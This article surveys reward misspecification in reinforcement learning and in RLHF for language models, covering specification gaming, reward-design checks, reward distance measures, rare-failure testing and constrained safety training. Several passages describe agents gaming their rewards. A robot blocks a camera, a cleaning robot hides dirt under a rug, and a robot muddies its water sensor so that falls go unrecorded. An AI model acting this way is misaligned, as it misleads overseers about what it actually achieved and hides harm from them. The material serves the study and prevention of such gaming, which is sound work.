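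Skalse and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which a robot had to grasp an object in front of a camera. The robot learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which led the model that supplied its reward to score it incorrectly. Corrupting the process that produces the reward is called reward tampering. Some researchers distinguish it from gaming a reward that works as designed, but Skalse and colleagues find the distinction unclear because a reward function could in principle prohibit tampering if the state includes the effects of tampering.

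### A cleaning robot that covers the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a small environment that makes it possible to count exactly how much an agent games its sensor. A robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one a disposal bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and drop it in the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts clean cells, including any covered by a rug. This score starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin.

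Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The exploiter covers all the dirt it finds, and the honest policy carries the dirt to the bin. She then trained a deep Q-network on one fixed layout for 500 episodes. Its reward was the change in the sensor's score plus potential-based shaping that guided it to the dirt and the bin.

| Policy | Final proxy reward | True reward |
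|---|---|---|
| Exploiter, written by hand | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Honest, written by hand | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | 23 | 0 |
| Trained with the added cost | 23 | 2 |

The sensor barely distinguishes the two handwritten policies. The network trained on the proxy covered two cells and delivered nothing.

To fix this, Osei defined a cost of 1 each time the agent covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Training subtracted twice this cost from the reward, so covering a cell earned $1 - 2 = -1$. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two units.

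The cost satisfies an exact identity. Over any episode,

$$\text{gain in proxy} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}.$$

A delivered unit adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. A unit that the robot covers, or picks up and never delivers, adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. Untouched dirt adds nothing to any of them. The robot can carry only one unit, so the final charge of 1 always accounts for any unit it is still carrying. If a designer capped the cost of every episode at $K$, the true reward would always be at least the gain in proxy minus $K$. Osei did not train an agent with such a cap.

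The identity also reveals how much the designer had to know. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the cost, the total reward apart from shaping and discounting is

$$\text{gain in proxy} - \lambda\,\text{cost} = \text{true reward} - (\lambda - 1)\,\text{cost}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the proxy and the cost together equal the true reward, although the agent never receives the true reward as a separate signal. Osei knew about both exploits when writing the cost, and a designer who has not thought of the rug cannot write that cost.

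The experiment does not isolate the effect of the cost either, because the second agent also trained for 300 more episodes, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of real cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. Removing the gain from covering dirt was evidently not enough to teach the agent the longer routine of collecting and delivering it.

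Some of the reported figures conflict. In the check of the identity, the first agent gained 2 on the proxy, which would make its final score 22, not the reported 23. A score of 22 would mean that covering was its only exploit, while 23 would mean that it also picked up a unit and kept it. The second agent reportedly abandoned nothing, but its cost of 1 without any covering means that it ended the episode still carrying dirt. The work is a preprint by a single author, who trained both agents on one layout and scored each final policy on a single run. It clearly shows that an agent can find such an exploit without help, but it is weak evidence that the fix would work elsewhere.

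### Rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly ask language models to write reward functions, so the model as well as the designer may misspecify the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a May 2026 study, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python reward functions for nine grid worlds and four simulated robots.

One of the most damaging failures was reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In one task, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward function gave 0.02 for every forward move, so 50 moves earned as much as the maximum reward for the task. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in about 5% of episodes. The function fails the loop test because the agent still earns this reward when it walks in a circle back to its starting point. The other recurring failure was misreading the environment,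 such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions.

Generated rewards were often useful where the task reward was sparse. On the key-and-door task, average success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 58.3%, though results varied enormously with the function the model wrote. Generated rewards did worse in the task with a hazard, where the agent had to cross a strip of lava through a gap. It succeeded in 64.4% of episodes without shaping, 63.1% with a handwritten reward, and 38.2% with a generated one. The success rate counts both deaths in the lava and episodes that ran out of time as failures, so the drop could reflect either.

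The researchers then let the model revise its code after short trial runs. This raised success on the lava task to 54.4%, still lower than with no shaping. On a harder task with keys and corridors, success was 11.5% when the model revised its code using only success and reward figures. Also giving it a fixed list of common failures, including flooding, raised success to 70.7%. Adding automatic warnings about the particular run raised it to 86.7%, but that last gain was within the noise.

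Much of the trouble therefore came from information missing from the prompt. When the first prompt contained a complete description of the environment and the list of failures, Haiku's first attempts reached success rates of 79.2% on the key-and-door task and 52.1% on the corridor task. The larger Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% and 84.2%. However, these tasks have a visible goal, and a language model that writes a penalty for a rare accident gets no such feedback from a trial run in which the accident never happens.

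### Whether stronger optimisation makes gaming worse

A flawed signal can look sound until the agent finds the flaw. Suppose the robot can muddy its sensor only by taking five particular actions in a row, choosing from six actions each time. If it acts at random, it finds the sequence on average once in $6^5 = 7{,}776$ attempts. After 1,000 attempts, there is an 88% chance that it has not found the sequence, in which case it takes the road for a true value of 8. After 100,000 attempts, it has almost certainly found it. Its training reward then rises from 8 to 9.89, while the true value drops from 8 to −0.11.

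In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues built flawed proxy rewards by hand for several environments and tested whether training on them led to reward hacking. According to Skalse and colleagues, it did in five of nine settings. In some cases, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Better optimisation can also produce behaviour that nobody anticipated. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated two-legged runner that learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator.

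Longer training can leave average success unchanged or improve it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* includes runs in which agents with generated rewards trained for 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000. Average success barely changed on the key-and-door task, from 58.3% to 57.9%, and rose from 31.2% to 54.8% on the corridor task. However, the increase in training was modest, and the averages combine good and bad reward functions, so they could hide a collapse in some runs.

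A better learner should show an unwanted behaviour more often if it is the best policy for the given reward, and less often otherwise. Stepping into lava to collect a refunded potential is never the best policy, but circling to collect a reward at every step, or crossing with a muddy sensor, can be. A designer therefore cannot rule out such behaviour by watching a weak agent behave well. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the policies available to the agent or the amount of optimisation. They consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable, and conclude that these should be used only to train a policy in a controlled setting, with separate validation before deployment.

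## Checking a shaped reward and the policy trained on it

A weak agent may behave well only because it has not yet found a flaw in its reward, so the designer also needs checks that don't depend on observing an agent. Some require only arithmetic on a few hypothetical trajectories.

### Ranking trips by hand

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for rewards and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for information the papers left out.

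The most useful check is whether the reward ranks trips the same way people do. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox's slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how easily a reward can favor the crash. If the car gets 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, driving four stretches and then crashing gives a return of 3, while staying parked gives 0. The researchers could do this calculation for nine of the published rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher return.

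The delivery robot's reward passes this check even when it is unsafe, because the check ranks single outcomes without accounting for how likely they are. With a penalty of 500, a fall is worth −500, staying at the depot 0, taking the road 8 and crossing safely 10, which is how the designer would rank them. But 500 is below the break-even penalty of 1,990, so the robot crosses every time.

Knox and colleagues therefore also compare a certain outcome with a gamble. They look for the indifference point, the risk at which the reward makes the two equally good, and ask whether people would accept that risk. For the road and a bridge that fails with probability $p$,

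$$10(1-p) - Cp = 8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{2}{C+10}.$$

A penalty of 500 gives a risk of one in 255. The designer can see that this risk is far too high without training a robot or knowing how often the real bridge fails.

For driving, the researchers converted the indifference point into kilometres per collision. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Five successes then offset one crash. If the crashed car covers half its route, driving breaks even with staying parked at one crash per 5.5 trip lengths, or every 55 km for 10 km trips. Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score at least as well as a parked car. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but a factor of 2,000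 leaves plenty of room for error.

One objection to a realistic collision penalty is that it may teach an unskilled learner to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that this is a problem with learning and should not change the definition of the task. The designer can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its full value as the car's driving improves.

Their other checks are quicker:

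- Separate the shaping from the true reward. Thirteen of the 19 papers shaped their rewards, for example by penalising lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. None of the eight shaped rewards studied in detail kept the two apart.
- Look for loopholes. If a trained agent does something odd, edit the recorded trip as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour, and compare the two returns. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour.
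- List the outcomes that matter and look for any that the reward omits or counts twice. A collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count the same dent.
- Be wary of a reward that someone adjusted until the agent behaved well. It may suit only that algorithm and that length of training. All eight research groups that described their process had worked this way, as had 92% of 24 experts in a survey that Knox reports.
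- Write down the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Nine of the ten papers studied in detail omitted something of this kind.

Knox also warns about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range before the agent receives it. If the robot's training software clips rewards to between −10 and 10, a penalty of 10,000 becomes a penalty of 10. Crossing the bridge is then worth 9.98 on average, so the robot crosses it.

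### Scoring the agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trips, or pairs of gambles over trips, and the designer ranks the same pairs by their expected return. The coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ pairs that tie only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

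The table applies it to the delivery robot, for a designer who values a fall at −10,000. The first column of scores compares a safe crossing, the road, staying at the depot and a fall. The second compares always crossing, always taking the road, choosing between them at random, and staying at the depot.

| Penalty for a fall | Score on single outcomes | Score on policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | −0.33 |
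| 500 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The useless penalty of 500 gets a perfect score on single outcomes, but on policies it scores no better than having no penalty. The penalty of 20,000 leads the robot to the right policy, but loses a third of a point because it ranks the random mixture below staying at the depot.

The second column is also harder to obtain, because someone has to judge a crossing that fails once in 1,000 attempts. If that person watches 100 recorded crossings instead, there is a 90% chance that she sees no falls, and she may well rank the bridge first.

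Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose rewards for a small task that had caused trouble in earlier studies. Having the coefficient raised their success at picking rewards that trained good policies by 41%, and 82% of them preferred having it. The differences were statistically significant, but the study was small and the task had no rare catastrophe. A reward with a perfect score can also be wrong about pairs that nobody compared. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the coefficient from choosing rewards to tuning and learning them.

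### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Sometimes the designer already has a reward she trusts and wants to know how far another one departs from it. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because harmless shaping can change every number. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores such changes. It first corrects each reward:

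$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters inside the brackets are states and actions drawn at random. If the designer adds a potential to state $s$, the first term falls by that potential and the term $-R(s,A,S')$ rises by the same amount, so the potential cancels. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way.

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is

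$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by potential-based shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Calculating it doesn't require a trained agent.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that follows the best policy for reward $R_B$ instead of the best one for $R_A$ loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

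in return under $R_A$. The constant $K$ must be large enough that no transition is more than $K$ times as common under either best policy as in the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that one of these policies makes, no finite $K$ will do and the guarantee disappears.

A reward can measure as close to the true reward and still train a bad policy if the data used for the measurement rarely includes the states where the two differ. A reward called Mirage matches the true reward in a maze except near one state behind a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. When the distance was measured on data from random movement, which rarely reached that state, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, compared with 0.036 for a reward learned from labelled examples. Yet agents trained on the learned reward had a true return of −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training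 on the true reward, while agents trained on Mirage got −30.4. When the data also included an expert's trips, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

A rare fall causes the same problem. If the designer samples 1,000 trips, half by each route, there is a 61% chance that no crossing ends in a fall. In that case, the distance between any two penalties is 0, so they all look identical.

The problem remains when falls are included at their natural rate. Rewards with fall penalties of 500 and 10,000 then have a correlation of 0.9965 and a distance of only 0.04, although the robot takes the bridge under the first and the road under the second. Both rewards drop so sharply at a fall that falls largely determine the correlation, and the difference of 2 between the routes barely affects it. EPIC's guarantee still holds, but it allows a loss of about 300 or more, while the robot actually loses 8.01 by taking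 the wrong route.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that handle this case better. One version first averages over the possible results of each action:

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is any fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then scales each corrected reward to the same size and measures the distance between them, which with ordinary Euclidean length lies between 0 and 2.

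With a penalty of 10,000, the bridge is worth −0.01 and the road 8, so the corrected values are −4.005 and 4.005. With a penalty of 500, the bridge is worth 9.49 and the road still 8, so the corrected values are 0.745 and −0.745. After scaling, these two rewards are opposites, so the distance between them is 2, the maximum. The distance between penalties of 10,000 and 20,000 is 0, because both rank the two routes, and every mixture of them, in the same order.

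If $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, the theorem guarantees that

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. A matching lower bound ensures that a large distance always reflects a real disagreement about some policies. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. In tests on small random environments with 49,152 pairs of rewards, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the return actually lost, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

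However, the bound is relative to the full range of possible returns, and a catastrophe makes that range very large. If the robot can also drive straight into the river, and the penalty is 10,000, returns range from −10,000 to 8, so choosing the wrong route lowers the return by less than a thousandth of the range. The distance between the penalties of 500 and 10,000 drops from 2 to 0.003, although the best policy under each is the same as before. The designer can avoid this by leaving out policies that no training run would produce, but she has to know which those are.

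Sampling also affects STARC. An average over 500 safe crossings gives the bridge a value of 10 whatever the penalty is, so the estimated distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues found the opposite error in a simulated robot arm. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 when it should have been 0, probably because sampling noise can only add to the estimate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes a further problem with EPIC, which evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) continues the work on samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

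Both distances also assume that episodes never end. If the designer forgets to reset the river's potential of −2,000 to zero at the end of an episode, the best policy changes, as shown earlier, but both distances from the correct reward are still 0.

### Two curves during training

Adding up the shaping rewards of real episodes catches that mistake. In every finished episode, the discounted total should equal the negative of the starting state's potential, and the training program can check this each time. With the forgotten river potential, the total is right on every safe trip and wrong by 2,000 on a fall, so the designer should run the check on an invented fall before training starts.

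She should also record the true return and the shaped return separately. Knox recommends plotting both against the number of training episodes. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return levels off or drops, the agent is probably exploiting the shaping. Only three of the eight shaped driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail reported returns at all. Most evaluated driving with other measures, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from the reward.

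The plot works well when failures are common, but it can miss a rare one. When the robot that smears mud on its water sensor switches from the road to the bridge, its expected true value drops, but the log records only the results of actual trips. There is a 37% chance that the next 1,000 crossings include no fall, in which case both curves rise together from 8 to 9.9.

A designer who worries about rare failures therefore needs to log quantities that every trip can affect. The share of trips that use the bridge would jump from 0 to 100% on the day the robot switched routes. The designer could also log the time spent in danger states, the safety critic's average estimate, the number of actions a shield blocks, and how often somebody has to clean the sensor. None of these measures harm, but a sudden change in any of them is a reason to review some recordings.

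Before the final evaluation, the designer should remove the shaping and continue training for a while on the true reward. Knox and colleagues point out that temporary shaping cannot change which policy is best after the shaping ends. The designer should then test the robot as it will be deployed, with exploration off and the same shield, if any.

Removing the shaping can also reveal that it had changed which route was best for the robot. If only a penalty of 2 at the edge of the bridge kept the robot on the road, the robot will go back to the bridge once the penalty is gone, because crossing is worth 9.99 again. The true reward then lacks an adequate penalty for falling, and the designer has to add one.

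### How many safe trips are enough

Suppose the finished robot makes $n$ test crossings without a fall. If each crossing fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The designer can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The boundary is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

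For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, after 3,000 crossings without a fall, the designer can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about one in 1,000. If the probability were exactly one in 1,000, she would still see no falls in 3,000 crossings about 5% of the time. To support a limit of one in 10,000, she needs 30,000 crossings without a fall.

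*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* used 1,500 test episodes per environment. Under the rule, even if all of them had been free of failures, they would only support a claim that the failure probability is below one in 500. The simulated humanoid of Uesato and colleagues fell once in about 110,000 episodes. To claim a rate that low for a similar agent, a designer would need 330,000 episodes without a failure.

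A test with one fall can still support the designer's claim, but it takes more crossings. With one fall in $n$ crossings, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about $4.7/n$, so she needs about 4,700 crossings to make the claim that 3,000 crossings without a fall would have supported. She should fix the number of crossings in advance. If she tests 20 versions of the robot, each with a failure probability of 0.001, and keeps any that completes 3,000 crossings without a fall, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

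The test must also match the conditions of use. If the robot falls only in high wind, 3,000 crossings on calm days don't measure the danger. If the robot takes the bridge on only 5% of its trips, 3,000 trips include about 150 crossings. If it never falls on those trips, the test supports a failure probability below one in 1,000 per trip, but only below about one in 50 per crossing. If the company later sends the robot over the bridge more often, the per-trip figure no longer applies.

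### Looking for failures on purpose

Measuring a small probability takes even more trips than ruling out a large one. Corso, Kim and colleagues calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) that estimating a failure probability of one in a billion with a relative error of 10% requires 100 billion plain simulations. Faster methods steer the simulator towards failures and correct for this with the importance weights described earlier.

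Uesato and colleagues, in their 2018 work on agent evaluation, first train a network to predict the failure probability $f(x)$ from a starting condition $x$, such as the shape of a track. The finished agent fails too rarely to supply examples, so the network learns from earlier, less reliable versions of the same agent. To find a failure, the evaluator runs the agent in the conditions with the highest predicted risk. To estimate how often it fails, the evaluator samples conditions with probability proportional to

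$$p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

and weights the results, where $p(x)$ is how often each condition really occurs. If the predictions are right, this choice gives the smallest possible variance. On the humanoid and a simulated racing car, the method found failures and estimated their rate several orders of magnitude faster than plain simulation, in minutes to hours instead of days.

For the robot that falls only in wind, $f$ is 0.1 during a wind warning and 0 otherwise, so every test crossing takes place during a warning. The evaluator multiplies the share of test crossings that end in a fall by 0.01, the frequency of warnings. She needs 900 crossings, instead of 99,900, for a standard error of 10% of the fall rate. She has to know only how often warnings occur, because the tests measure how often the robot falls in wind, whereas the designer of the earlier simulator had to supply the fall rate herself.

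The approach depends on weak and strong agents failing in similar places. Suppose ice causes a fifth of the falls, but no early version of the robot reached an icy bridge, and the network predicts no risk from ice. The evaluator then never tests on ice and estimates a failure probability of 0.0008 instead of 0.001, however many crossings she runs. She can guard against this by running some tests under ordinary conditions. This is called defensive importance sampling, and it also limits the variance.

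#### Steering the whole episode

Choosing the starting condition is not enough when the danger depends on what happens along the way. Corso and colleagues therefore treat every disturbance during an episode, such as a gust or an error in a sensor reading, as the move of an opponent. A learned policy picks the disturbances. The method repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes under the current disturbance policy.
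2. Sort them by how close they came to failure.
3. Count the worst fraction as failures for now, even if none of them truly failed.
4. Adjust the policy to make similar disturbances more likely, and repeat until the worst episodes are real failures.

The simulator must measure how close each episode came to failure. For a robot that could slide off a bridge, distance from the edge would work. If the bridge deck instead gives way without warning, all safe crossings look equally close to failure, so sorting them by closeness is arbitrary.

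Small changes to the probability of each disturbance also multiply over a long episode. If the opponent makes each of 100 disturbances 1.1 times as likely as in reality, the whole sequence becomes about 14,000 times as likely. The weights then vary so widely that the estimate can be poor.

Methods that only look for failures can keep finding the same kind and miss others. Corso and colleagues show this with adaptive stress testing, an earlier method, which repeatedly found the same way to topple an inverted pendulum. They instead train several disturbance policies at once so that each can cover a different way of failing, and weight every episode by its average probability under all of them. On the pendulum, their estimates were more accurate than those from plain simulation and used fewer samples.

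*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also turns the environment into an opponent, but updates its estimates after each step instead of each episode. Let $v(s)$ be the estimated probability of failure from state $s$. The opponent multiplies the probability of moving to a non-terminal state $s'$ by $v(s')/v(s)$. At the depot, the robot's failure probability is 0.001, and a wind warning raises it to 0.1. The opponent therefore makes warnings 100 times as likely, raising their probability from 0.01 to 1. On the bridge, it makes a fall ten times as likely, raising the probability from 0.1 to 1. Every simulated trip then ends in a fall with a weight of $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, so a single trip gives the correct failure probability. Choosing these disturbances requires knowing $v$, so in practice the method learns $v$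 and the disturbances together.

In a small grid world with moving lava and a failure probability of about 0.004, this method reached a stable estimate after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for plain simulation. The difference in computing time was smaller because this method's episodes were longer. It used about 8,900 time steps in total, while plain simulation used about 78,300, roughly nine times as many. This method's estimates also varied less, and plain simulation would have needed roughly 80,000 episodes to be as consistent.

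The method needs a simulator in which the evaluator can adjust the disturbances and knows the true probability of each one. For larger problems, Xu and colleagues replace the table of estimates with learned approximations, and their convergence proof no longer applies. They report that this version needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the alternatives in simulated driving and a lunar-landing task.

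#### Dense training for vehicle tests

In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues used a related approach to test an automated car. Their simulated traffic learns when to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the test car. Most moments of a drive contain no useful information about accidents, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. They then drove a real car on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic, and reported that the tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic would have.

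All of these savings assume that the evaluator knows how often dangerous conditions arise. If the evaluator assumes that wind warnings are in force on 1% of trips but the true figure is 2%, 900 windy crossings will give a precise estimate of 0.001 when the robot's real failure probability is 0.002. Such an error matters less in a search for failures, because a fall in the simulator is worth investigating whatever its probability. But a search that finds no falls does not put a limit on their probability, because it may not have covered the conditions that cause them.

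### Harm that the test does not record

All of these tests count an episode as a failure only if the evaluator's measure records one. If she relies on the robot's water sensor, and the robot has learned to cover it with mud, the sensor will record no falls in 3,000 crossings, although about three robots will have ended up in the river. An adversarial search cannot help, because the opponent also looks for episodes in which the sensor registers water. Counting the robots that return to the depot would expose the problem within a few thousand crossings, because the robot cannot influence the count and nobody used it as a reward.

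Counting falls separately still misses other kinds of damage. In 3,000 test crossings, the robot that keeps close to the inside railing would knock down about 15 people, but the only change in its safety record would be fewer falls. A better fall penalty, longer testing or a more thorough search for falls would not reveal these injuries.

Knox and colleagues' check for missing outcomes may catch this case in advance if somebody thinks to include pedestrians among the people the robot affects. Otherwise, the designer can have people watch complete recordings of randomly chosen crossings and report anything they dislike. By the rule of three, these reviewers must watch 600 crossings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one pedestrian knocked down, and 3,000 for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 crossings. They also have to recognise the harm, and it has to happen during the recording.

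## Rare harmful behaviour in language-model training

Developers train language models with the same kind of reinforcement learning used for the delivery robot. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response to a user's prompt. A harmful response is harder to define than the robot's fall into a river, because harm is a matter of judgement. Training produces too many responses for people to judge them all, so a second neural network grades them. Prompts also vary without limit, so developers cannot list the dangerous conditions in advance, the way the robot's designer could list wind and ice.

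A harmful behaviour that is rare per query can still occur often when a model has many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day. At one billion queries a day, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million occurs about 1,000 times a day. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 queries with no harmful responses only rules out rates above about three in 1,000, which is about three million harmful responses a day at that volume.

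### A reward model and a cost model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing pairs of responses. A reward model $R$ learns scores that predict their choices. For a prompt $x$, it predicts that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The language model is then trained to raise this score, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Because there is only one score, the annotators must weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

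In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels set the zero point of $C$, so that unsafe responses get positive costs and safe ones get negative costs.

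Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. This is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ sets a safety margin. A multiplier on the cost rises and falls during training, as it does for the robot. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for using an average, and adds that Safe RLHF needs a lot of memory and computation because it trains three models.

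Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model and added the prompts that had produced harmful answers to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and ratings of helpfulness rose. In a separate comparison, fixed weights on the cost did worse than the multiplier. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and intermediate weights of 1 and 2 brought smaller improvements than the multiplier did. Dai and colleagues call the fixed-weight method reward shaping, but it is not potential-based, since its purpose is to change which responses are best.

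A harm rate of 2.45% is still about 25 times the robot's failure probability on the bridge. A version of the cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe, which is accurate enough when half of all responses are harmful but not when harm is rare. A much better grader might recognise every harmful response and wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones. If one response in a million were harmful, it would still flag about 10,000 harmless responses for every harmful one, so training that penalised flagged responses would mostly penalise harmless ones.

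### Limiting the cost of each response

The robot's cost is 0 or 1, but the cost in Safe RLHF can be negative, so an especially safe response can offset a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. In their example, two responses with costs of −10 and 5 have an average cost of −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. They also started training from a model whose average cost was below the limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training on the average cost did not make the model safer.

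Suppose a grader gave the robot a cost of −1 for each safe crossing and 100 for a fall. A robot that always crossed, and fell once in 1,000 crossings, would have an average cost of $-0.999 + 0.1 = -0.899$, so it could keep crossing under an average-cost limit of zero.

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, counts only the positive part of each cost. The language model trains on

$$R(x,y) - \lambda \max\{0,\, C(x,y)\}.$$

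The robot's average cost is now 0.1, and no number of safe crossings can offset it. After each update, the weight $\lambda$ increases in proportion to the average violation, up to a cap, and never decreases. A safe response earns reward only for being helpful, so the model gains nothing by making a cautious refusal more cautious.

With a 0-or-1 cost, taking the positive part changes nothing, and RePO becomes an ordinary penalty whose weight can only grow. RePO still averages violations over the prompts in each batch. A response with a cost of 5 that occurs once in a million responses adds 0.000005 to the average, and most batches contain no example of it.

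### Limiting the tail of the cost

Several later methods replace or strengthen the limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a pessimistic version of the limit, then tests the finished model with a statistical confidence bound. This reduces the risk of accepting a model because a small sample looked safe by chance. However, the bound applies to the average cost, so a model that gives a few very harmful responses can still pass if most of its responses are safe.

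Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of the new model's responses do not exceed, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ the same for the reference. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\}\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa.$$

The weights $w$ determine which part of the distribution matters. Putting all the weight on the highest costs makes the method focus on their average, the CVaR.

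With equal weights, this constraint is looser than a limit on the average, because it counts improvements and ignores anything that got worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model's responses have a cost of −11 in 99% of cases and 100 in the rest. The integral is $0.99 \times 11 = 10.89$, which satisfies the experiments' requirement of $\kappa = 10$. The average cost is −9.89, so the new model would fail the matching limit of −10 on the average. Chittepu and colleagues prove that RAD reduces the chosen risk measure by at least $\kappa$ only if the new model is no worse than the reference anywhere in the distribution. They report that this condition typically nearly holds by the end of training.

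The table gives the percentage of responses that the graders judged safe. The RAD results are for the version with CVaR weights.

| Method and grader | Model | Before | Safe RLHF | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePO, cost model | Alpaca-7B | 44.0 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| RePO, GPT-4 | Alpaca-7B | 23.7 | 51.2 | 72.0 |
| RePO, cost model | Llama3.2-3B | 41.6 | 76.7 | 91.5 |
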